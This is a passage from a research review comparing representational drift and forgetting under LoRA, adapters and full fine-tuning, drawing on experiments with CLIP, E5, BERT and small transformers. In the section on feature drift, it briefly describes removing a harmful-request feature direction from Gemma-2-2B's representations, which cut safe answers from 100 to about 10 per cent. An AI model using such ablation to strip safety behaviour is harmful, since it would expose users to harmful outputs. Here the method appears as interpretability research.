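In the supplementary results for 39 tuned models, the change in entropy had a correlation of 0.585 with mean CKA to the base model, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. On the satellite images, mean CKA was 0.815 with LoRA and 0.694 with full fine-tuning. LoRA stayed closer to the base model, as is usual, but Xia does not give the learning rates of these two models. The attention measurements used 200 images. If the CKA calculation used the same images, with one vector per image, both scores are probably too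 high.

Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rate may be unfair, because the two methods can need different rates. On the cat and dog task, LoRA hardly learned at the lowest rate, reaching only 19.1 per cent accuracy. It reached 91.9 per cent at the highest rate, while full fine-tuning's best result was 91.2 per cent, at a rate five times lower. LoRA still changed attention less when each method used its best rate. It lowered attention entropy by 0.75 per cent, while full fine-tuning lowered it by at least 1.57 per cent at every rate.

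The same problem seems to have been worse in Pandey's main experiment. Pandey trained BERT-base on four GLUE tasks in sequence (RTE, MRPC, CoLA and SST-2), using five seeds and a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods. Training on later tasks reduced accuracy on the earlier ones by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Yet final average accuracy across all four tasks was 64.5 per cent with full fine-tuning and 59.5 per cent with LoRA.

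These figures are enough to work out how well each method had learned the tasks in the first place. The losses apply to the first three tasks, so adding three-quarters of the average loss to the final accuracy gives the average score immediately after training on each task:

- Full fine-tuning: 64.5 + 0.75 × 19.9 ≈ 79.4 per cent
- LoRA: 59.5 + 0.75 × 0.6 ≈ 60.0 per cent

A model that always gave the most common answer would also average about 60 per cent on these four tasks. LoRA apparently learned very little at this learning rate, which is a fifth of the rate He and colleagues used for bottleneck adapters. Pandey's result therefore cannot show how much LoRA would have forgotten if it had learned the tasks as well as full fine-tuning did.

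### Comparing the methods after equal learning

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by comparing the methods at equal progress on the new task. The paper does not cover transformers. Its theory describes a network with one hidden layer, and its largest experiment used ResNet-18, a convolutional image network.

They trained a network on one task and then on a second, and tracked its error on both. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the current errors on the first and second tasks, and the superscript s marks their values at the switch between tasks, then

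forgetting = log(ε₁ / ε₁ˢ)

transfer = log(ε₂ˢ / ε₂).

Forgetting and transfer both start at zero. If the error on the first task doubles, forgetting is log 2, or about 0.69. Marchetta and colleagues recorded each method's forgetting when it first reached a given level of transfer, so a method can't appear to forget less just because it learns slowly.

One study first trained ResNet-18 from scratch to recognise 50 classes of everyday images, then taught it 10 new classes with either full fine-tuning or rank-8 LoRA. It tried a range of learning rates for each method, used the best one, and repeated the runs with three seeds. At equal transfer, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning. LoRA also forgot less when training continued to six tasks, and in a small network trained ten times on handwritten digits.

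In these experiments, Marchetta and colleagues froze the output layer for the first task before training on the second task, so any forgetting had to come from changes in the hidden layers. Forgetting therefore measures representational drift, but it misses changes that the old output layer does not respond to.

In the theoretical model, LoRA's advantage depended on how completely the network had learned the first task. The network had ten hidden units and was trained to imitate a "teacher" network with five. If the second task began early in training, before the units had specialised in particular features of the teacher, LoRA led to less forgetting than full fine-tuning at equal transfer. If the units had already specialised, training with LoRA reused them for the new task and led to just as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. The second result comes from equations without a matching experiment,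 and it uses different starting weights in the output layer. It is unclear which case a pretrained transformer resembles more closely.

As LoRA's rank increased, transfer improved until the rank reached the number of features in the new task and then levelled off, while forgetting continued to grow. Low rank did not keep updates away from the features needed for the first task. In ResNet-18, the half of the channels most important to that task received about half of LoRA's update, as they would by chance. Freezing the most important units or channels reduced forgetting with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

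### A protocol for comparing drift

A convincing comparison of bottleneck adapters, LoRA and full fine-tuning in BERT has to separate the effect of the tuning method from that of the training settings. A researcher could do this as follows.

1. Train each method at four or more learning rates, over a range wide enough for task performance to decline at both ends. The ranges need not be the same for all methods. Use one rate for all layers, and test layer-wise decay as a separate condition.
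2. Repeat this with several adapter widths and LoRA ranks. Rank changed which method did better on skin lesions, and capacity affected drift on some tasks in *SliceFine*.
3. Use at least five seeds for every setting. Kutlusan and Li repeated one run with the same seed and found that the Dice score could differ by 0.013, as much as the largest gap in their comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on polyps.
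4. Save models throughout training, and compare drift where the methods reach the same validation score. Allow enough time for the slower methods. In Kutlusan and Li's experiments on breast ultrasound, rank 16 beat rank 4 by 0.030 on one test set after 20 epochs but by only 0.001 after 40.
5. Run every model on the same few thousand tokens, taken from both task examples and general text, and record the vectors at the end of each layer.
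6. Compute cosine RSA and debiased CKA at every layer.

RSA and CKA respond to different changes, so a result that appears in both is more reliable. Measuring directly how far the vectors have moved would also help, because CKA ignores rotation. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), which compares several ways of training a language model on a series of tasks, shows that CKA and distance moved can disagree. On mathematics text, the Merged method had the lowest CKA with the original model, at 0.13, but the Shared method had moved the vectors further.

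Different learning rates can lead to the same accuracy, so each method will produce a range of drift scores at any given accuracy. A comparison should plot the whole range at each layer. If adapters cause less drift than full fine-tuning at every suitable learning rate, the method itself is the likely reason. If the ranges overlap, full fine-tuning might have caused as little drift with a lower learning rate.

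Comparing three methods at four learning rates with five seeds takes 60 runs per task, using one adapter width and one LoRA rank. Xia carried out 80 runs in total. BERT is quick to fine-tune, so the comparison is feasible.

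## Does low drift mean that pretrained knowledge is retained?

Models that drift less usually forget less, but low drift does not guarantee retention. Among 48 fine-tuned copies of the image model CLIP, those that stayed closest to the base model generally kept the most of their original ability. In other experiments, models with similar drift lost very different amounts of ability, and some models stopped showing an ability long before their representations of it decayed. These results differ partly because "retained" can mean four different things.

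### Four meanings of retention

Suppose a developer tunes BERT to sort film reviews and wants to know whether it has retained its knowledge of grammar.

- **A new probe can read it.** The developer trains one to label parts of speech from the tuned model's hidden representations. If it succeeds, the information is still there, though the model may no longer use it. By this test BERT kept most of its grammatical information after full fine-tuning, as Merchant and colleagues found.
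- **The model's own output layer still uses it.** The developer gives the tuned model the old task, with the old output layer and no further training. A lower score than the base model's is forgetting in the usual sense.
- **Brief retraining recovers it.** The developer trains the tuned model on the old task for a few steps. If the score returns much faster than the ability first developed, something useful must have survived.
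- **The developer can restore the base model.** Removing a bottleneck adapter and putting back the original normalisation settings restores the base model exactly, however far the representations had drifted. After full fine-tuning, the developer needs a saved copy.

Restoring the base model does not test what the tuned model can do. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) points out that a researcher who evaluates a LoRA model through an unmodified copy of CLIP is measuring the pretrained model, so the result would look like perfect retention.

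Probe results also depend on how well the researcher trains the probe. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) trained two probes to classify banking questions from the same vectors, produced by the text model E5. The probe with 2,000 training examples and a fixed setting reached 63.5 per cent accuracy, and the one with 10,000 examples and a carefully chosen setting reached 92.05 per cent. After Tonmoy fine-tuned E5, the weaker probe improved to about 78 per cent, while the stronger one barely changed, at about 93 per cent. Fine-tuning probably made the vectors easier to classify without adding information, but a researcher with only the weaker probe could easily have mistaken its improvement for a gain in information.

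### How similarity and retention come apart

The four base vectors used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), show how this can happen. Suppose an output layer labels an input positive when 2x + y > 0, where x and y are the two coordinates. It labels the first two inputs positive and the last two negative. The table shows the effect of changing the vectors but not the output layer.

| Change to every vector | CKA with the base model | Labels unchanged with the old output layer | Labels a new probe can recover |
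|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse its direction | 1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Add (3, 0) | 1 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Multiply the first coordinate by 10 | 0.71 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Reversing the vectors rotates them by 180 degrees, which affects neither CKA nor cosine RSA. Both scores stay at 1 even though the output layer gets every label wrong.

In larger layers, CKA can fall much further without any loss of information. In the earlier example, an adapter of width 1 stretched one of 100 equally strong directions tenfold, which lowered CKA to 0.20. A new probe would only have to give that direction a tenth of the weight to compensate. An output layer that already ignored the direction would still give the same answers.

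CKA can also stay high when a layer loses information. Suppose four nouns have the vectors (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the second coordinate records whether the noun is singular or plural. If tuning sets that coordinate to zero, no probe on this layer can tell singular from plural, but CKA between the original and tuned vectors is still 0.99995 because the coordinate accounted for so little of the variance. Brief retraining might recover the distinction if an earlier layer had kept it.

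A trained network's behaviour can change greatly even when CKA remains high. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes training vision-language models to stop complying with harmful requests. In one experiment, the researchers trained LLaVA this way on text, then tested it on harmful visual inputs. The attack success rate fell from 86 to 1 per cent, although debiased CKA for those inputs was still 0.95. This was the exception among six combinations of model and experiment. In the other five, lower CKA went with a larger effect on the type of input not used in training.

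Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that two classifiers can give identical outputs from different hidden representations. For example, one can multiply a hidden coordinate by a constant and divide its output weight by the same constant. The paper also tests methods for making an image network forget one class of images. Four of the methods cut accuracy on that class to zero and kept accuracy on the other classes above 97 per cent. On images of the forgotten class, CKA between these networks and networks trained without the class ranged from 0.09 to 0.63, while networks trained separately without the class averaged 0.80 with one another.

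### The evidence from CLIP

Xia's study of CLIP gives the strongest evidence that drift predicts forgetting. CLIP can sort images into categories without any training examples by comparing each image with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Fine-tuning CLIP on one task often damages this ability, called zero-shot classification, on other tasks.

Xia tuned a 12-layer version of CLIP on the satellite-image and cat-and-dog tasks from the matched-learning-rate comparison, using either full fine-tuning or rank-8 LoRA. Xia ran each method on each task at four learning rates with three seeds, for a total of 48 runs of six epochs each. Retention was the tuned model's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 everyday categories, as a percentage of the base model's.

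To measure drift, Xia averaged the CKA of the classification token over all 12 layers, using about 200 unlabelled images from the new task. Predicting retention this way required no images or labels from the task that the model might forget. CKA had a rank correlation of 0.960 with final retention, and CKA measured after the first epoch had a correlation of 0.959.

Xia then repeated the analysis, without changing it, on two new tasks, classifying textures (DTD) and traffic signs (GTSRB). In these 48 further runs, the correlation was 0.952 at the end of training and 0.938 after one epoch. The next table shows the settings with the best validation accuracy for each task and method, averaged over three seeds. Food-101, which contains pictures of dishes, is a second zero-shot test.

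| New task and method | New-task accuracy | CKA | Retention on CIFAR-100 | Retention on Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, full fine-tuning | 97.2% | 0.802 | 41.2% | 83.6% |
| Satellite images, LoRA | 95.2% | 0.900 | 86.4% | 99.0% |
| Cats and dogs, full fine-tuning | 88.3% | 0.676 | 21.8% | 39.7% |
| Cats and dogs, LoRA | 89.9% | 0.935 | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Textures, full fine-tuning | 71.8% | 0.743 | 21.4% | 33.8% |
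| Textures, LoRA | 71.2% | 0.945 | 85.0% | 87.4% |
| Traffic signs, full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 0.711 | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Traffic signs, LoRA | 80.8% | 0.876 | 67.2% | 97.6% |

LoRA had higher CKA and higher retention than full fine-tuning on all four tasks. It learned traffic signs much less well, but on the other three tasks the two methods scored within about two points of each other.

Models with similar CKA can retain very different amounts of pretrained knowledge. The fully fine-tuned traffic-sign model had a slightly higher CKA than the cat-and-dog model but kept only a third as much accuracy on CIFAR-100. Retention also depends heavily on the test dataset. The fully fine-tuned satellite model lost more than half of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only a sixth on Food-101.

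The correlation of 0.96 comes partly from large differences between training settings. Higher learning rates increased both drift and forgetting. With full fine-tuning on satellite images, for example, retention fell from 55.0 per cent at the lowest rate to 3.7 per cent at the highest. When calculated separately for each combination of task and method, the correlation between CKA and retention averaged 0.787.

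CKA was also less useful than a simpler measure for choosing among runs with similar accuracy, as a developer might need to do. Among the satellite runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, the run with the highest CKA had a retention of 50.1 per cent, compared with an average of 41.2 per cent for a run picked at random. Choosing the run in which CLIP's final output vectors changed least gave 56.9 per cent. Across the 48 runs, retention had a correlation of −0.92 with the change in output vectors and −0.84 with relative weight change. The runs cover only 16 distinct settings, too few to show that CKA is better than either measure.

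The first-epoch measurement might have been less useful under a different training schedule, such as one in which the learning rate rose more slowly. Xia's learning rate rose quickly and then declined, so the median run made 40 per cent of its final weight change in the first epoch. The ranking of the runs by CKA barely changed after that.

**Moving back towards the base model.** Xia also averaged the weights of fully fine-tuned satellite models with those of the base model:

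W = (1 − α)W₀ + αW₁,

where W₀ are the base weights, W₁ the tuned weights, and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, retention rose from 43.9 to 90.8 per cent, and the averaged models still classified 94.5 per cent of satellite images correctly. This is a cheap way to recover lost ability if the developer has kept the base weights. It doesn't show that the tuned model still had the ability, because half of every averaged weight comes from the base model. Nor does it show that drift causes forgetting, since averaging changes the weights, the representations and the outputs together.

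Training only the last layer of CLIP at a learning rate of 0.0001 moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did at 0.00003, yet it retained 83.8 per cent of the zero-shot accuracy, compared with 22.3 per cent for full fine-tuning. Retention depended more on which weights changed than on how far they moved. CKA averaged over layers would probably be higher for last-layer training, correctly indicating better retention, but partly because the first 11 layers are frozen and score exactly 1. The average therefore cannot fall below 11/12, or about 0.92, even if the last layer changes completely.

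### Training that keeps similarity high

To find out whether drift itself causes forgetting, a researcher has to change drift deliberately and see what happens. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis*, took a step in this direction with a 12-layer vision transformer and five sets of medical images. Their method, RepSim, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

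‖Σ − QᵀΣ₀Q‖².

Here Σ₀ is the covariance matrix of the base model's final-layer vectors, Σ is the same matrix for the tuned model, and Q is a trainable rotation. The penalty discourages changes in how the variance is spread across directions, but allows all the vectors to rotate together.

Average CKA with the base model rose from 0.52 under ordinary full fine-tuning to 0.68 with RepSim, while the average score on the new tasks fell by only 0.99 points, from 72.02 to 71.03. Much of the drift in ordinary fine-tuning was therefore unnecessary for learning these tasks. Zu and colleagues also tried adding 1 − CKA to the loss directly, which raised CKA to 0.76 but lowered the average score by 3.23 points.

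The penalty limits drift only indirectly, because it measures change in the covariance matrix, which doesn't depend on which input has which vector. If tuning swapped the vectors of the second and third inputs in the four-vector example, the penalty would be zero, but CKA would fall to 0.5. In practice, CKA rose on four of the five datasets and fell from 0.58 to 0.55 on the fifth. Starting from the base model may have kept most inputs' vectors close to their original positions.

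Zu and colleagues did not report accuracy on any task that the base model could already do, so their experiment does not settle whether pretrained knowledge is retained. Instead, they measured sharpness, which is how much the loss on the new task can rise when the weights change slightly. They treat low sharpness as a sign that a model will generalise well. RepSim reduced average sharpness by 42 per cent, but by only about 13 per cent when one dataset of eye images is excluded. They also show that, in an ordinary photograph of a bird, the model no longer attended to the bird after full fine-tuning on skin lesions, but still did with RepSim. This suggests that RepSim may retain more pretrained knowledge, but accuracy on a large set of such photographs would be a much better test.

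*From Weights to Features* (2026) proposes a more detailed version of the same idea for LoRA models that learn several tasks in sequence. It measures how far the activation of each sparse-autoencoder feature has moved from its value in the base model. This could detect the loss of a small but important feature that CKA would miss, such as the one for singular and plural nouns.

### Similar drift, different losses

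Tonmoy set out to show that the same amount of drift can have very different consequences. The base model, E5-base-v2, turns texts into vectors so that a search program can find passages relevant to a question. Tonmoy trained it with rank-4 LoRA in two ways. The first continued its retrieval training by bringing the vectors of questions and matching passages closer together. The second trained it to predict missing words, as in BERT's pretraining.

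The table compares these models with a fully fine-tuned one and with a copy of E5 that had random noise added to its weights. The last two columns show the change in retrieval score on web searches (MS MARCO) and medical questions (NFCorpus).

| Change to E5 | CKA with base | Web search, points | Medical search, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, retrieval training | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise in the weights | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
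| Full fine-tuning, retrieval training | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| LoRA, missing words in Wikipedia | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| LoRA, missing words in web passages | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

Retrieval training left the scores nearly intact, while training to predict missing words lowered them by about 10 points on web search. The drop was about as large when the missing-word training used the same web passages as the retrieval training, so the choice of text was not responsible.

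Tonmoy describes CKA as fixed at about 0.83, but it was 0.884 after LoRA retrieval training and 0.807 after missing-word training on the same passages. When Tonmoy measured CKA on medical passages instead of web questions, the values were further apart, at 0.908 and 0.738. Models that drifted more also generally lost more performance, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between CKA and retained performance for either test. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five models, but it fits Xia's results better than Tonmoy's title suggests.

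The results show that small differences in CKA can accompany large differences in retention. The loss on web search was more than three times as large at a CKA of 0.820 as at 0.854. The two closest CKA values in the table are 0.884, for LoRA with retrieval training, and 0.880, for random noise. Noise did slightly less damage than LoRA on web search but nearly five times as much on medical search, although Tonmoy gives no spread for the noise result. Similar CKA values therefore did not indicate which abilities were at risk.

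In a further experiment with BERT, the model that drifted least also improved least. After missing-word training, each text kept an average of 84 per cent of its ten nearest neighbours from the base model, and medical search improved by 1.2 points. After retrieval training, each text kept only 32 per cent, but search improved by 16 points. BERT started as a poor retrieval model, scoring only 7 per cent, so this experiment shows that useful learning can require a lot of drift, but it doesn't measure how much BERT forgot.

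Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the relation between drift and forgetting depends on the training objective. They compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own successful attempts. Plotted against changes in hidden activations, forgetting followed a different curve for each kind of training. A single curve fitted both when they used the change in the model's output probabilities:

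KL = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y) / p(y)),

averaged over inputs from the new task, where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the base model and the tuned model give to answer y. This is the measure that predicted forgetting best in their small image network. In their experiments with language models, it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues used simple distances between activations, not CKA, so the comparison does not show how CKA would have done.

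### Behaviour can disappear first

A model can lose a behaviour while keeping the representations behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026), using small transformers trained on an artificial language. Its grammar gives several interchangeable ways to write each symbol, much as synonyms express one meaning. After pretraining, they removed half of these alternatives from the data and continued training on the rest.

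The models soon stopped producing the removed alternatives. To test whether the models still encoded the meaning of these alternatives, Luo and colleagues replaced part of a sequence with a removed alternative of the same meaning and compared the hidden representations of the two versions within the same model. The representations stayed almost identical long after the models had stopped producing the alternatives. The models could also still use removed alternatives in the preceding text to predict what came next. Both abilities declined together, but only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

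The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate. With Adam's steps of roughly the learning rate η, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps if they all push in the same direction, but only about η√t if their directions are random. Moving a distance D therefore takes about

- D/η steps when the training signal is consistent
- (D/η)² steps when the movement comes from noise.

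So cutting the learning rate to a tenth should delay the first kind of change by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. In experiments at three learning rates, the loss of behaviour scaled as predicted for the first kind, and the decay of representations scaled as predicted for the second. Luo and colleagues conclude that random weight changes slowly accumulate and degrade the representations, even after the model has stopped producing the removed alternatives.

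A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the decay without affecting the early loss of behaviour. Ordinary weight decay could make that decay happen earlier. On a bottleneck adapter, weight decay pulls the model towards the base model, so it might act like the penalty. Luo and colleagues did not test this.

A test with natural language gave a similar result. Luo and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer model on English and French, then trained it only on English. Well before 100 steps, the model stopped writing French, but its ability to distinguish coherent French from shuffled words declined only after about 100. When they reintroduced French before that decline, the model recovered it immediately, but after the decline it relearned French much less well. The pattern was similar with English and Turkish. In larger code-writing models, the gap between the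 two declines appeared only in some cases.

The decay of representations thus indicated well whether brief retraining would still work, but poorly when the behaviour would disappear. Luo and colleagues compared two inputs within one model, not the tuned model with the base model, so a drift curve might not show the same delay.

The image networks in *Erased, but Not Gone* also kept recoverable information about a class they no longer recognised. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned these networks on a small part of the data for that class and counted the epochs until accuracy reached 90 per cent. They report that the networks relearned the class faster when their representations still differed from those of networks trained without it.

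### Old features in new uses

Fine-tuning can also keep most of a model's features while changing when they activate. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base language models, then used them to reconstruct the hidden representations of the models' chat versions. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features and used 100 at a time. Unexplained variance grew by about 5 per cent when the researchers switched from ordinary text to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when they switched from the base models to the chat models.

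Similar representations in the two models do not fully explain this success. For 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, the cosine similarity between the base and chat vectors was below 0.9. For these tokens, the features active in both models made up only 10 to 50 per cent of those active in either. The base model's features still described the chat vectors fairly well, but in different combinations.

Galichin and colleagues tested whether the change in how features are used affected behaviour. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they found the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests relative to harmless ones, and combined them into one direction. Removing this direction from the hidden representations reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent. Features chosen in the same way from the base model had a much weaker effect, and only 5 of the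 64 features were in both sets.

A probe might therefore find a feature in both models even though the feature's role has changed. The evidence that fine-tuning creates few new features is weaker, because a dictionary of 65,536 features can describe many vectors it was not trained on, and autoencoders trained directly on the chat models reconstructed their activations better.

### Which parts change matters too

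A drift score also gives no indication of whether the changed parts matter for a given task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares the two in four fully fine-tuned models. The researchers ran each model on normal texts and on versions with the important words masked, then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the right answer. A connection's score is the average of

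(sensitivity of the answer to the receiving component's input) × (change in that input when the words are masked).

They checked these estimates by replacing the signals along the 400 highest-scoring connections with signals from the masked texts. Performance fell by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent when they did the same to 400 random connections. The most important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most.

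Training on one task tended to cause more forgetting of another when the two shared more of these connections. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance. A small change in a shared component could therefore do more harm than a large change elsewhere, even though the large change would lower CKA more.

### When drift is a useful warning

Xia's experiments disagree less with those of Tonmoy and those of Shenfeld and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. Xia varied the task, the tuning method and the learning rate, but always trained CLIP to classify images. Drift ranked those runs well by how much pretrained knowledge they retained. It was harder to interpret in the other experiments, which compared different training objectives, such as retrieval with predicting missing words, or imitation with reinforcement learning.

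*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It reports that under fixed training conditions, a model's progress on a narrow task and its loss of broader abilities follow a shared curve, and that many techniques for stabilising training mainly change how fast the model moves along it. Drift would then roughly indicate how far a model has moved along the curve. A different objective could put the model on another curve, where the same amount of drift would affect its abilities differently. The paper also reports that models whose weights moved similar distances could differ greatly in their general abilities.

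Drift is therefore most useful for comparing runs that share a base model, a training objective and a set of test inputs. If one run has a much lower CKA than the others after the first epoch, the developer has good reason to test it for forgetting or lower its learning rate. High CKA is weaker evidence that a model is safe to use, because CKA misses several kinds of change. If labelled examples of an old task exist, testing the model on them is better. In Xia's study, accuracy on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images after one epoch correlated at 0.967 with final retention, though CKA did almost as well without labels.

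Even if drift and forgetting were reliably linked, that would not show that low drift makes a model better at new tasks. Kutlusan and Li's results with LoRA on polyp images illustrate this.

### What is known about bottleneck adapters

Most of this evidence comes from full fine-tuning and LoRA. Xia and Tonmoy used both, while Luo and colleagues used full fine-tuning, as did the study of causal importance. Only Zu and colleagues tested a bottleneck adapter. They compared rank-4 LoRA with AdaptFormer, an adapter for vision transformers, at a width of 64.

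| Method | New-task accuracy | CKA with base | Accuracy with RepSim | CKA with RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapter | 79.83% | 0.517 | 77.56% | 0.742 |
| LoRA | 73.34% | 0.847 | 73.74% | 0.865 |

The bottleneck adapter drifted much further than LoRA, but it also learned the task better. LoRA's high retention in CLIP therefore does not guarantee that bottleneck adapters would retain as much. RepSim reduced the adapter's drift, which confirms that the adapter's design does not by itself keep representations close to the base model, but it also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The paper does not name the dataset for these results, so we cannot tell from them whether the adapter drifted more or less than full fine-tuning. It also does not report the adapter's scores on old tasks.

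He and colleagues found cross-lingual gains with bottleneck adapters. These gains are the closest evidence on retention, but something other than low drift could have caused them. Xia's experiment would be easy to extend with adapters of several widths. If adapters retained more pretrained knowledge than full fine-tuning at the same CKA, something other than low drift would have to explain part of their advantage.
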